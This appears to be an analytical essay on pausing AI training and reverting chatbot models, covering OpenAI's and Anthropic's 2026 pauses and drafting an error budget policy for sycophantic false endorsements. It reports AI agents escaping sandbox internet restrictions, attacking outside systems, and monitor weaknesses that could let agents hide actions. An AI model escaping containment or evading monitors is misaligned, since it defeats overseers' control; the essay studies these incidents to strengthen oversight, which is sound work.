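Users seldom ask a company to bring back a faulty software build, because its replacement does the same job with fewer errors. But two language models never do quite the same job. GPT-5 may have been better at mathematics than the model it replaced and, in some people's opinion, worse at conversation, so an engineer can't tell from an error count which model users should have.

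The removal in August was an upgrade, but a company that reverts a model for safety reasons could face similar protests. Users in the A/B test had liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. If OpenAI had left it in use for a year, many users would have got used to being told that they were right, and reverting it would have taken that away. OpenAI reverted it within days, so few people had time to become attached to it.

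A company can reasonably promise notice before it retires a model for commercial reasons, but extending that promise to reversions is dangerous. If a model is helping people to harm themselves, two weeks' notice would let the harm continue for two more weeks. Altman's promise in August 2025 concerned the retirement of a popular model, and a company that makes such a promise should exclude urgent safety reversions from it in writing.

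### What OpenAI paused in the summer of 2026

Pausing a training run takes nothing away from users, though it can be expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes the company's response after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each job and let some resume under tighter controls.

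OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to secure its research environments, test them with simulated attacks, and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer while researchers looked for evidence of good behaviour in smaller runs. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

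According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI placed a further restriction on Astra on 7 August. It said it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities, and paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. This resembles the exemption for security fixes during a freeze, because researchers need to run the model to find out whether it is safe.

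Of these measures, only the restriction on Astra has a fairly clear basis in OpenAI's existing rules. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI acted cautiously by restricting Astra before confirming on 1 September that it was Critical.

The two-week pause seems to have been a matter of judgement. OpenAI described it as giving its standards time to catch up with its models, and did not cite a clause that required it. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That commitment depends on what executives feel, so a more optimistic executive could have let the training continue without breaking it.

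OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, would like slowdowns of this kind to become more common until the industry has shared safety requirements, backed by outside auditors, governments or international organisations. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* reports that he argued in an essay that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The essay did not announce a slowdown. Until the shared requirements exist, each company has to decide for itself when to stop, knowing that its competitors may not stop.

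### A 30-minute limit for individual runs

In August OpenAI also introduced a much more precise trigger for individual training runs. If its monitoring finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to prove that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the run. Fortune (2026) describes the pause as immediate.

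The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. An engineer who is merely unsure has to stop the run. This makes sense if a pause is cheap compared with a real breach. Suppose a needless pause costs $200,000 in idle computers and lost time, and a breach that nobody stops costs $20 million:

probability at which a pause is worthwhile = $200,000 ÷ $20,000,000 = 1%

On these figures, the teams should pause even if 99 out of 100 alerts are false. But people who have seen 99 false alarms may dismiss the next one too quickly, so the rule works well only if the monitoring is fairly accurate.

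The monitoring also works only if it reveals what the model is doing. Part of it examines the model's written reasoning, and Fortune notes that research, including work at Anthropic, has shown that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real goals. Pachocki said OpenAI had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning.

### The September pause

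On 20 September 2026 an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got round the restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, which led to confusion about whether anyone should stop it. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute limit applied to this alert, they took about five times as long as it allowed.

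OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out further attack tests on its systems. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, although the training had already penalised this kind of behaviour.

The safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. If a safety case lists its assumptions, a company has a reason to stop when one turns out to be false, because the argument no longer holds. The company could make that stop automatic. OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it "subsequently decided" to pause the others, which suggests that no rule required the wider pause.

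OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after its September pause but did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those 22 days, anyone relying on OpenAI's public statements would have thought training was still paused. OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. That is correct only if OpenAI counts from the day of the incident, so the wider pause was probably a little shorter.

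| What OpenAI paused in 2026 | How long | Condition for resuming | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research jobs in which advanced models could run code or reach the internet, from July | Depended on the job | Each job had to be safe to resume, if necessary after changes | A response to the attack on Hugging Face |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring | Judgement |
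| The largest planned training run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place | Judgement |
| Astra work below the new security standard, from 7 August | Depended on the job | The job had to meet the standard | Version 2's rule on Critical models |
| Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models, in September | Until 1 October | The gap closed and further attack tests carried out | Judgement, after an assumption in a safety case had failed |

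OpenAI appears to have met its two conditions for ending the September pause. It used teams of AI agents to attack its own research environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training. It claimed only that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, not that escape had become impossible.

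OpenAI itself decided that this was enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Developers and SREs can both look up an error count to see whether a freeze should end, but outsiders had to take OpenAI's word that it had met its conditions. They also could not object before training resumed, because they didn't know it was about to.

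### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic also stopped some of its work that summer, after disclosing at the end of July that its models had got into other organisations' systems during tests. In a post of 31 August 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused for several weeks its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.

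Anthropic had removed its general commitment to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy in February, and the remaining duty to delay covers only highly capable models, so the pause looks voluntary. On 14 August, according to Axios, Anthropic said that it would not be required to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The later post does not contradict this, because a company can stop its riskiest training tasks and continue to develop the model. Two companies with different written rules did rather similar things that summer, so the incidents may have influenced them more than the rules did.

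### The means to stop and the authority to use them

In November 2026 OpenAI's *Control Room* announced a central way to stop research jobs within 35 seconds of a decision. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI already had ways to take down models that serve outside users.

The time before the decision can be much longer than the stop itself. Under the August procedure, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. With a 35-second stop, the whole sequence takes just over an hour. In September, part of the delay was technical, since the run should have stopped by itself. But the reviewers also weren't sure whether to stop it, and a faster switch wouldn't have shortened that part of the delay.

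OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty by making clear that any one of the three teams may stop a run alone. Its description of the August procedure leaves this open. Suppose each team independently has a 90% chance of recognising a real emergency, and a 5% chance of wanting to stop a harmless run:

| Who must agree to stop | Real emergency stopped | Harmless run stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three teams | 73% | 0.01% |
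| Any one team | 99.9% | 14% |

If a needless stop does 1% as much harm as a missed emergency, then with these figures any one team should be able to stop the run unless fewer than about one alert in 190 is a real emergency. Requiring all three teams to agree would protect the research schedule, but more than a quarter of real emergencies would be missed.

Google's on-call engineers already work much like this. At the Play team's first threshold, the SRE on call may roll back a release and only has to inform the developers. This works because a mistaken rollback does little harm, since the developers can release the same version again the next day.

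Pausing a training run is easy to undo. Researchers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can usually continue from the last copy, having lost some time and money. It is therefore reasonable to let the engineer on call pause a run without permission. Replacing a chatbot's model is harder to undo, because users notice both the replacement and the return. It still makes sense to let the engineer on call restore last week's version after an update goes wrong, as one did in April 2025. Someone more senior should probably decide whether to replace a model that people have used for a year, unless it is causing serious harm.

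A training run should be harder to restart than to stop. The Play team's SRE can roll back a release within minutes, but the team lifts a freeze only after it has dealt with the cause. OpenAI's safety case guidelines, under which three senior people approve a run, could work the same way for training. OpenAI published them two days before it resumed training on 1 October. If it applied them to the restart, the people who approved it were much more senior than those it had paged.

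OpenAI has not described what happens if an executive tells the paged teams to let a run continue. An SRE at Google who refuses such an order can point to a policy the executive signed and to a manager in a different part of the company. Teams at OpenAI could point to the 30-minute rule, but the company published it as a description of its "current implementation", which its leaders can presumably change at any time.

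## An error budget policy written for a chatbot

OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers training runs and starts with an alert about a single run. A policy for a chatbot in use could start with a count of bad answers, as Thurgood's policy for the mobile game starts with a count of failed requests. The company would have to define a bad answer precisely enough to count it, and exclude the worst harms from the count.

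### Published proposals

No major AI developer seems to have published an error budget policy for its own chatbot. Engineers do set reliability targets for services that run on language models, but these targets may not cover the quality of what the model writes. In conference slides, Bloomberg (2025) gives one such service a target of 99.9% and counts a request as successful unless the server returns an error code, even if the reply is full of false statements.

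Proposals that do count behaviour mostly concern agents. The post *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026) describes open-source software from Microsoft that companies can use to control their agents. The software automatically restricts an agent's capabilities if more than 1% of its actions break the company's rules, and the restriction lasts until the agent's score recovers. But an agent with fewer capabilities has fewer chances to break a rule, so its score might recover before anyone has fixed the agent. The post describes no way to override the restriction or appeal against it.

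In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) propose raising or lowering an agent's autonomy depending on how much of an error budget its bad decisions have used up. They believe this is new, though Microsoft had described the automatic restriction of autonomy four months earlier. Their three studies classify failures, tools and deployments, but don't test whether such a budget prevents failures.

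The nearest thing to a budget for a chatbot comes from Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*. Bajaj allows five failures per 1,000 requests if customers use the system and one if it makes credit decisions or sorts patients by urgency. A critical failure counts as three and a minor one as half. The worked example contains a mistake, however. A credit assistant has one critical and one high-severity failure in 100,000 requests:

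weighted failures = 3 + 2 = 5

rate per 1,000 requests = 5 ÷ 100 = 0.05

share of budget = 0.05 ÷ 1 = 5%

Bajaj gives 50% and issues a warning. In a real policy, a tenfold slip like that could start a freeze that nobody needed.

### One fault and its budget

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, and the company counts one fault: the chatbot tells a user that their false factual claim is true. Someone told that Sydney is the capital of Australia can usually recover from the mistake. The company wants 99.95% of conversations to be free of the fault. These numbers, and those in the policy and scenarios below, are illustrative.

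daily budget = 0.0005 × 10,000,000 = 5,000

28-day budget = 28 × 5,000 = 140,000

Real faults can be about this common. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT's traffic for OpenAI. One was using the web browser as a calculator and behaving as if it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this 35.2 times per 100,000 conversations, which would use 70% of the budget here.

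The fault normally occurs in 0.02% of the chatbot's conversations, or 2,000 a day. Then an update raises the rate to 0.12%, a burn rate of 2.4. In a sliding 28-day window, the ordinary faults use 56,000 of the 140,000 that the budget allows. The update adds 10,000 faults a day, so the remaining 84,000 run out in 8.4 days. If the company counted only from the day of the update, the budget would seem to last 11.7 days.

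Nobody can read 10 million conversations a day, so the company draws a random sample of 20,000 each day. Each fault in the sample represents 500 in the full traffic, so the 28-day budget becomes 280 sampled faults.

| True fault rate | Faults expected in a day's sample | Chance of 12 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02% (normal) | 4 | 0.1% |
| 0.05% (target) | 10 | 30% |
| 0.12% (after the update) | 24 | 99.7% |

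An alarm at 12 faults would therefore catch the update after its first full day, with about one false alarm every three years at the normal rate. At the target rate, chance alone moves the 28-day total by up to about 12%, or 33 sampled faults, in either direction in most periods.

The company could also look for the fault before releasing an update. Williams and colleagues take recent conversations, have the new model write the next reply, and count the faults. Their forecasts are generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. A forecast five times too low would put this update at 0.024%, which looks harmless. For the calculator fault, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. The method is still useful, because a high forecast can stop an update before any customer sees it, but the company would still need to count faults after release even if the forecast was low.

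### Mistakes by the automated judge

Reading 20,000 conversations a day is still too much for people, so the company would use an automated judge, a language model that labels the chatbot's replies. Judges make two kinds of mistake, and with rare faults the false alarms quickly swamp the real cases. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, face this problem at Pinterest, where they estimate every day how often users see forbidden content. If *θ* is the true rate, *r* the share of real faults that the judge catches and *f* the share of good replies that it wrongly flags, then:

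reported rate = *rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*)

Consider one judge that catches 90% of faults but flags 0.05% of good replies, and another that never raises a false alarm but misses four faults out of five:

| | True rate | Judge with false alarms | Judge that misses most faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.02% | 0.068% | 0.004% |
| Target | 0.05% | 0.095% | 0.010% |
| After the update | 0.12% | 0.158% | 0.024% |

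If the company took these figures at face value, it would freeze releases permanently with one judge and never with the other. A judge could realistically miss most faults. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines one that caught about a fifth of the defects in a set of real conversations with transaction agents, and warns that a reported rate near zero is almost no guide to the true rate.

Dobi and colleagues give a correction:

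*θ* = (reported rate − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

The correction works only if the company knows *f*. If the judge reports 0.095% and *f* is 0.05%, the chatbot is exactly on target. But the product team could argue that *f* is really 0.07%, which would lower the corrected rate to 0.028%, and the safety team could argue for 0.03%, which would raise it to 0.072%. To measure *f* to within 0.01 of a percentage point, people would have to check about 190,000 good replies.

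Having people check everything the judge flags takes much less work. The first judge would flag about 14 conversations a day in normal times and 32 after the update, which two reviewers can manage. Similarly, when their figures jump, Dobi and colleagues rerun the judge on the same items and send the most influential ones to experts before accepting the rise as real.

Faults that the judge misses are harder to find. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a mental health chatbot, clinicians reviewed 600 random conversations without knowing how the software had labelled them. If reviewers find no missed cases among *n* conversations, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, or 0.5% for 600 conversations. That is ten times the fault rate this policy allows. To lower this bound to 0.01%, reviewers would have to read 30,000 conversations. The company could instead mix a few hundred known faults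 into the sample and see how many the judge catches, though known faults may be easier to spot than new ones.

A broken judge can go unnoticed for longer than a budget period. Five of the 36 public incidents that Bajaj collected involved a faulty evaluation, and the median time to discover those five was 720 hours, or 30 days. Five cases are too few for a reliable median, but they suggest testing the judge on a schedule, even when its numbers look normal.

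### What counts as flattery

Most server errors come with a code that settles whether they count as failures, but chatbot replies have no such code. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) gave the same replies from a small model to two judges, and in one condition DeepSeek rated 6.67% of them sycophantic while GPT-4o-mini rated 35.30% sycophantic. The disagreement seemed to be mostly about hedging, since a reply that neither endorses a false claim nor refutes it can count as acceptable or as partial agreement. GPT-4o-mini also made plain mistakes, such as marking a reply as sycophantic for correctly explaining that camels' humps store fat, not water.

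If two judges differed by the same factor over this chatbot, one would report 0.02% and the other about 0.11%, more than twice the target. A company could end a freeze by replacing its judge, without changing the chatbot.

People disagree too, particularly about broad definitions. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) examined whether models take the user's side in accounts of personal conflicts, and found that its human annotators agreed 75.2% of the time. At that rate, two reviewers would disagree on about 95 of the roughly 380 conversations that the first judge flags in four weeks, which is a third of the budget. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators applied a definition with three conditions to 48 conversations. Their agreement was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

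A narrower definition can produce higher scores. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a judge and individual annotators scored 0.90 to 0.93 on a similar scale when they labelled whether a model's answer was sycophantic, but only 0.28 to 0.48 when they labelled which type of drift had occurred.

This is a good reason to count only endorsements of checkable false claims, and to state that hedging does not count. But the company would then miss much of what users disliked about GPT-4o in April 2025, since a chatbot can praise a terrible business plan without stating anything false. It could track that kind of flattery separately without letting it trigger a freeze. In Google's *The One with Parker Barnes, Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, and AI*, a member of the Gemini safety staff asks whether a sycophantic model is a safety issue or a quality issue, and leaves the question open.

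### The draft

The job titles, like the numbers, are illustrative.

1. Scope. This policy covers one fault: the user makes a false factual claim and the chatbot tells them it is true. Hedging does not count. The policy applies to new weights, prompts, filters, tools and any other change that can affect replies. It does not cover severe harm, and unspent budget is never a reason to release a model that the safety framework would withhold.
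2. Target. In any 28 days, 99.95% of conversations are free of the fault.
3. Count. Each day the measurement team draws 20,000 random conversations. An automated judge flags possible faults, two reviewers confirm them, and the team adds an estimate for missed ones. The budget is 280 faults in 28 days of samples. Nobody may train the chatbot on the judge's labels, or change the judge during a freeze.
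4. Reverting. If a day's sample contains 12 or more faults, the engineer on call restores the last version that met the target and tells the head of product afterwards. If that version is more than 14 days old, the head of reliability decides.
5. Freeze. At the 281st fault, the release system blocks all changes. The head of reliability lifts the block once the total is within budget, or earlier if the team has removed the cause and the last seven samples contain 70 faults or fewer.
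6. Exemptions. Reversions, security fixes and urgent safety fixes may go out during a freeze if they contain nothing else. The safety engineer on call decides what qualifies.
7. Overrides. The head of product may use two in any 365 days. Each releases one named change, to at most 5% of users for the first two days.
8. Appeals. An arbiter from outside product and research settles disputes about the count or the wording within two working days, and the freeze continues meanwhile. The board's safety committee appoints the arbiter, who can't waive the policy.
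9. Severe harm. Anyone on call may restrict the chatbot at once if there is credible evidence that it could help someone cause mass harm. Only the board's safety committee may lift the restriction.
10. Record. The company records every reversion, freeze, exemption, override and appeal, with the name of the person who decided, the reason, the count at the time and the result 28 days later. The committee reads the record each quarter.
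11. Changes. The heads of product, safety and reliability must all agree to change this policy. A change takes effect after 60 days and never during a freeze.

The 12-fault alarm matters more than the freeze when an update is bad. If the engineer reverts the update after two days, the extra faults come to 20,000 and the 28-day total peaks at about 54% of the budget, so releases can continue. If nobody reverts it until the budget is used up, the bad days stay in the window for almost 20 more days. The early exit in clause 5 can shorten the freeze to a week.

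The policy counts overrides over a rolling year so that nobody has a leftover one to use up in December. The head of product holds them because she is responsible for launches, and the 5% limit restricts the damage if she is wrong.

### A slow drift before a launch

Tipton and Bramley advise teams to "war-game" an escalation policy with hypothetical cases, because these reveal edge cases and unclear wording. Suppose the company plans to launch a voice assistant on day 21, and from day 0 the chatbot's fault rate creeps up by 0.005 percentage points a day:

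| Day | Fault rate | Faults expected in the sample | Share of 28-day budget used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.02% | 4 | 40% |
| 6 | 0.05% | 10 | 46% |
| 8 | 0.06% | 12 | 51% |
| 18 | 0.11% | 22 | 98% |
| 19 | 0.115% | 23 | 104% |

The engineer on call probably gets an alarm by day 7. Clause 4 requires her to restore the last version that met the target, but the rate might have risen without a new version, perhaps because users have started asking about different things. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within one release than between releases, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this.

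The draft should therefore require the engineer to compare how the current and previous versions answer the same recent conversations before reverting. If the old version is just as bad, restoring it would disrupt users without fixing the problem. The comparison should take hours, so it should not keep a faulty update in place for days.

The freeze begins on day 19, two days before the launch. The head of product appeals, arguing that the users have changed, rather than the chatbot. The arbiter rejects the appeal because the policy counts faults whatever their cause. The head of product then uses an override, and the voice assistant launches to 5% of users.

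Only about 1,000 of the 20,000 sampled conversations would come from those users. Even at a fault rate of 0.12%, the company would expect about one fault a day among them, too few to tell a bad launch from a good one. The measurement team would have to draw a separate sample of 20,000 from the group's roughly 500,000 daily conversations.

A successful launch also enlarges the budget. If traffic doubles to 20 million conversations a day, the 99.95% target allows 10,000 faults a day instead of 5,000. That seems fair for a web server doing twice as much work, but a regulator might reasonably care more that a chatbot confirms falsehoods to twice as many people.

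### An urgent safety fix during a freeze

On day 22, with the freeze still in force, somebody publishes a prompt that gets the chatbot to explain how to break into a common brand of home router. The safety engineer has several ways to stop it, and Google's podcast gives a rough idea of how long each takes:

| Fix | Time | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block the exact wording | Quick to deploy | Fails as soon as someone rephrases the prompt |
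| Train on a narrow slice of behaviour | A couple of hours, plus as long again to deploy | Google keeps most details of the technique private |
| Retrain the last stage of the model | Weeks | Slow, and may change other behaviour |

The block on the exact wording clearly qualifies for the exemption and can go out at once. A retrained model is harder to exempt because Clause 6 requires an exempt change to contain only the fix, and nobody can guarantee that retraining changes only one behaviour. The sensible reading is that filters and narrow fixes are exempt, while a retrained model waits for the freeze to end or goes out under an override. The block gives the company time to wait.

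The exempt fix can do harm that the budget doesn't count. If a broad filter wrongly blocks one harmless conversation in 1,000, it turns away 10,000 users a day, but the policy counts only false endorsements as faults. Google's safety staff recommend watching how often a filter fires. A sudden jump from 5% to 10%, for example, probably means something has changed. The company could make every exempt fix expire after seven days unless the safety engineer has checked a sample of what it blocked.

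Suppose instead that the fix makes the chatbot more agreeable and adds 1,000 false endorsements a day. The policy should still allow the release, because stopping the chatbot from helping a new kind of burglar matters more than avoiding a thousand small falsehoods. The team can see from the higher count what to repair next.

### Evidence of a capability for mass harm

An outside tester now reports that the chatbot gave her accurate help with making a dangerous virus more contagious. The fault rate is back at 0.02%, most of the budget is left, and the ordinary clauses allow releases to continue.

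The count can't reliably detect an event this rare. If the chatbot gave such an answer once a day, each daily sample would have a 0.2% chance of including it, and four weeks of samples about a 5% chance. Even if 560,000 sampled conversations contained no dangerous answer, the upper bound from the 3/*n* rule would still be more than 50 a day. Williams and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their simulations, where a test of one million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

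Clause 9 therefore applies regardless of the error budget. The engineer on call can make the chatbot refuse questions about virology, move all users to an older model, or take the chatbot offline. She doesn't need proof, and the head of product can't overrule her. The safety framework determines whether the company may release the next version. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 companies that had published protocols for severe risks.

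Under this clause, a mistaken report on a Friday evening could leave medical students without answers until the directors meet. The committee could let its chair lift a restriction alone once two independent biologists have rejected the report in writing. Lifting the restriction would still be slower than imposing it, just as resuming a training run should be slower than pausing it.

Someone can also keep a matter out of clause 9 by calling the evidence weak. Under the draft, the on-call engineer judges whether evidence is credible, so her manager may press her to wait. Requiring every report of such evidence to reach the committee within a day, even those nobody acted on, would make that pressure easier to detect.

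### Objections to the analogy

The draft leaves severe harm out of the budget because no company could decently allow itself any, but the fault it does count, endorsing a false claim, can also cause severe harm. If a user falsely claims that his neighbours are poisoning him, agreeing with him could be dangerous. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the same share of this chatbot's conversations showed such signs, there would be 1,000 of them a day, and at the target rate the chatbot would endorse a false claim in one of them every two days.

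Giving severe cases more weight doesn't solve this. Under Bajaj's weights, six minor failures equal one critical failure, so a company could offset a critical failure by preventing six minor ones. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes a better structure, an "autonomy budget" for coding agents. It subtracts expected losses due to failures from the value of the work, but treats security rules as constraints that no amount of value can outweigh.

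The equivalent for the chatbot would be to take conversations with signs of a mental health crisis out of the budget and investigate every confirmed fault in them. The company would have to search for these conversations, since a daily sample would contain only about two. It would also have to accept some uncertainty, because the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

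Another objection is that the budget refills, but some harms don't reverse. After 28 days, a false endorsement drops out of the count, but a user who stopped taking his medication because of it may still be ill. A chatbot that met its target exactly all year would endorse about 1.8 million false claims without ever triggering a freeze. The sliding window is reasonable for deciding whether to release the next update, which depends on how the chatbot is behaving now, but it is a misleading account of the harm done. The company should also keep a running total that never resets, and when it confirms a fault, it could look for similar conversations and send those users a correction.

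The people harmed by a fault may also have no say in the target. A product manager who sets the SLO for a web shop loses customers if she sets it too low. But a chatbot's flattery may please the user and hurt somebody else, as when it confirms a carer's wrong dose for a patient. Following Bramley's advice to look for complaints before tightening a target would then leave the target too loose, because the carer is content and the patient has never heard of the chatbot.

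Averages make this worse because, as DZone's practitioner article *Building SRE Error Budgets for AI/ML Workloads* warns, good overall figures can hide unfair treatment of some users. If 1% of the conversations are in a language the chatbot handles badly, with a fault rate of 2%, they produce 2,000 faults a day. If the rate for all other conversations is 0.02%, the daily total is about 3,980, comfortably within budget. Separate targets for each widely used language would expose the problem. Publishing the definition and the measured rates, and having an outsider draw the sample, would also help the people affected to object, but it wouldn't give them a vote, and the draft has no good answer to that part of the objection.

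Safety staff may also report to the executive who wants the launch. An automatic freeze spares them an argument over each release, but it moves the pressure to the measurement team. A head of product who can't lift the freeze may ask that team whether some of those endorsements were really hedges, and if she influences their pay, they will be tempted to agree. The measurement team should therefore report to the arbiter, but the draft doesn't say so.

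The chief executive is harder to restrain. He can replace the heads of safety and reliability with people who will agree to a looser policy, which takes effect 60 days later. The delay gives the committee time to notice and object. If the directors won't use their power over him, the policy can still catch an ordinary bad update, but it can't protect the company from a chief executive who wants the chatbot to flatter users because he thinks it's good for business.
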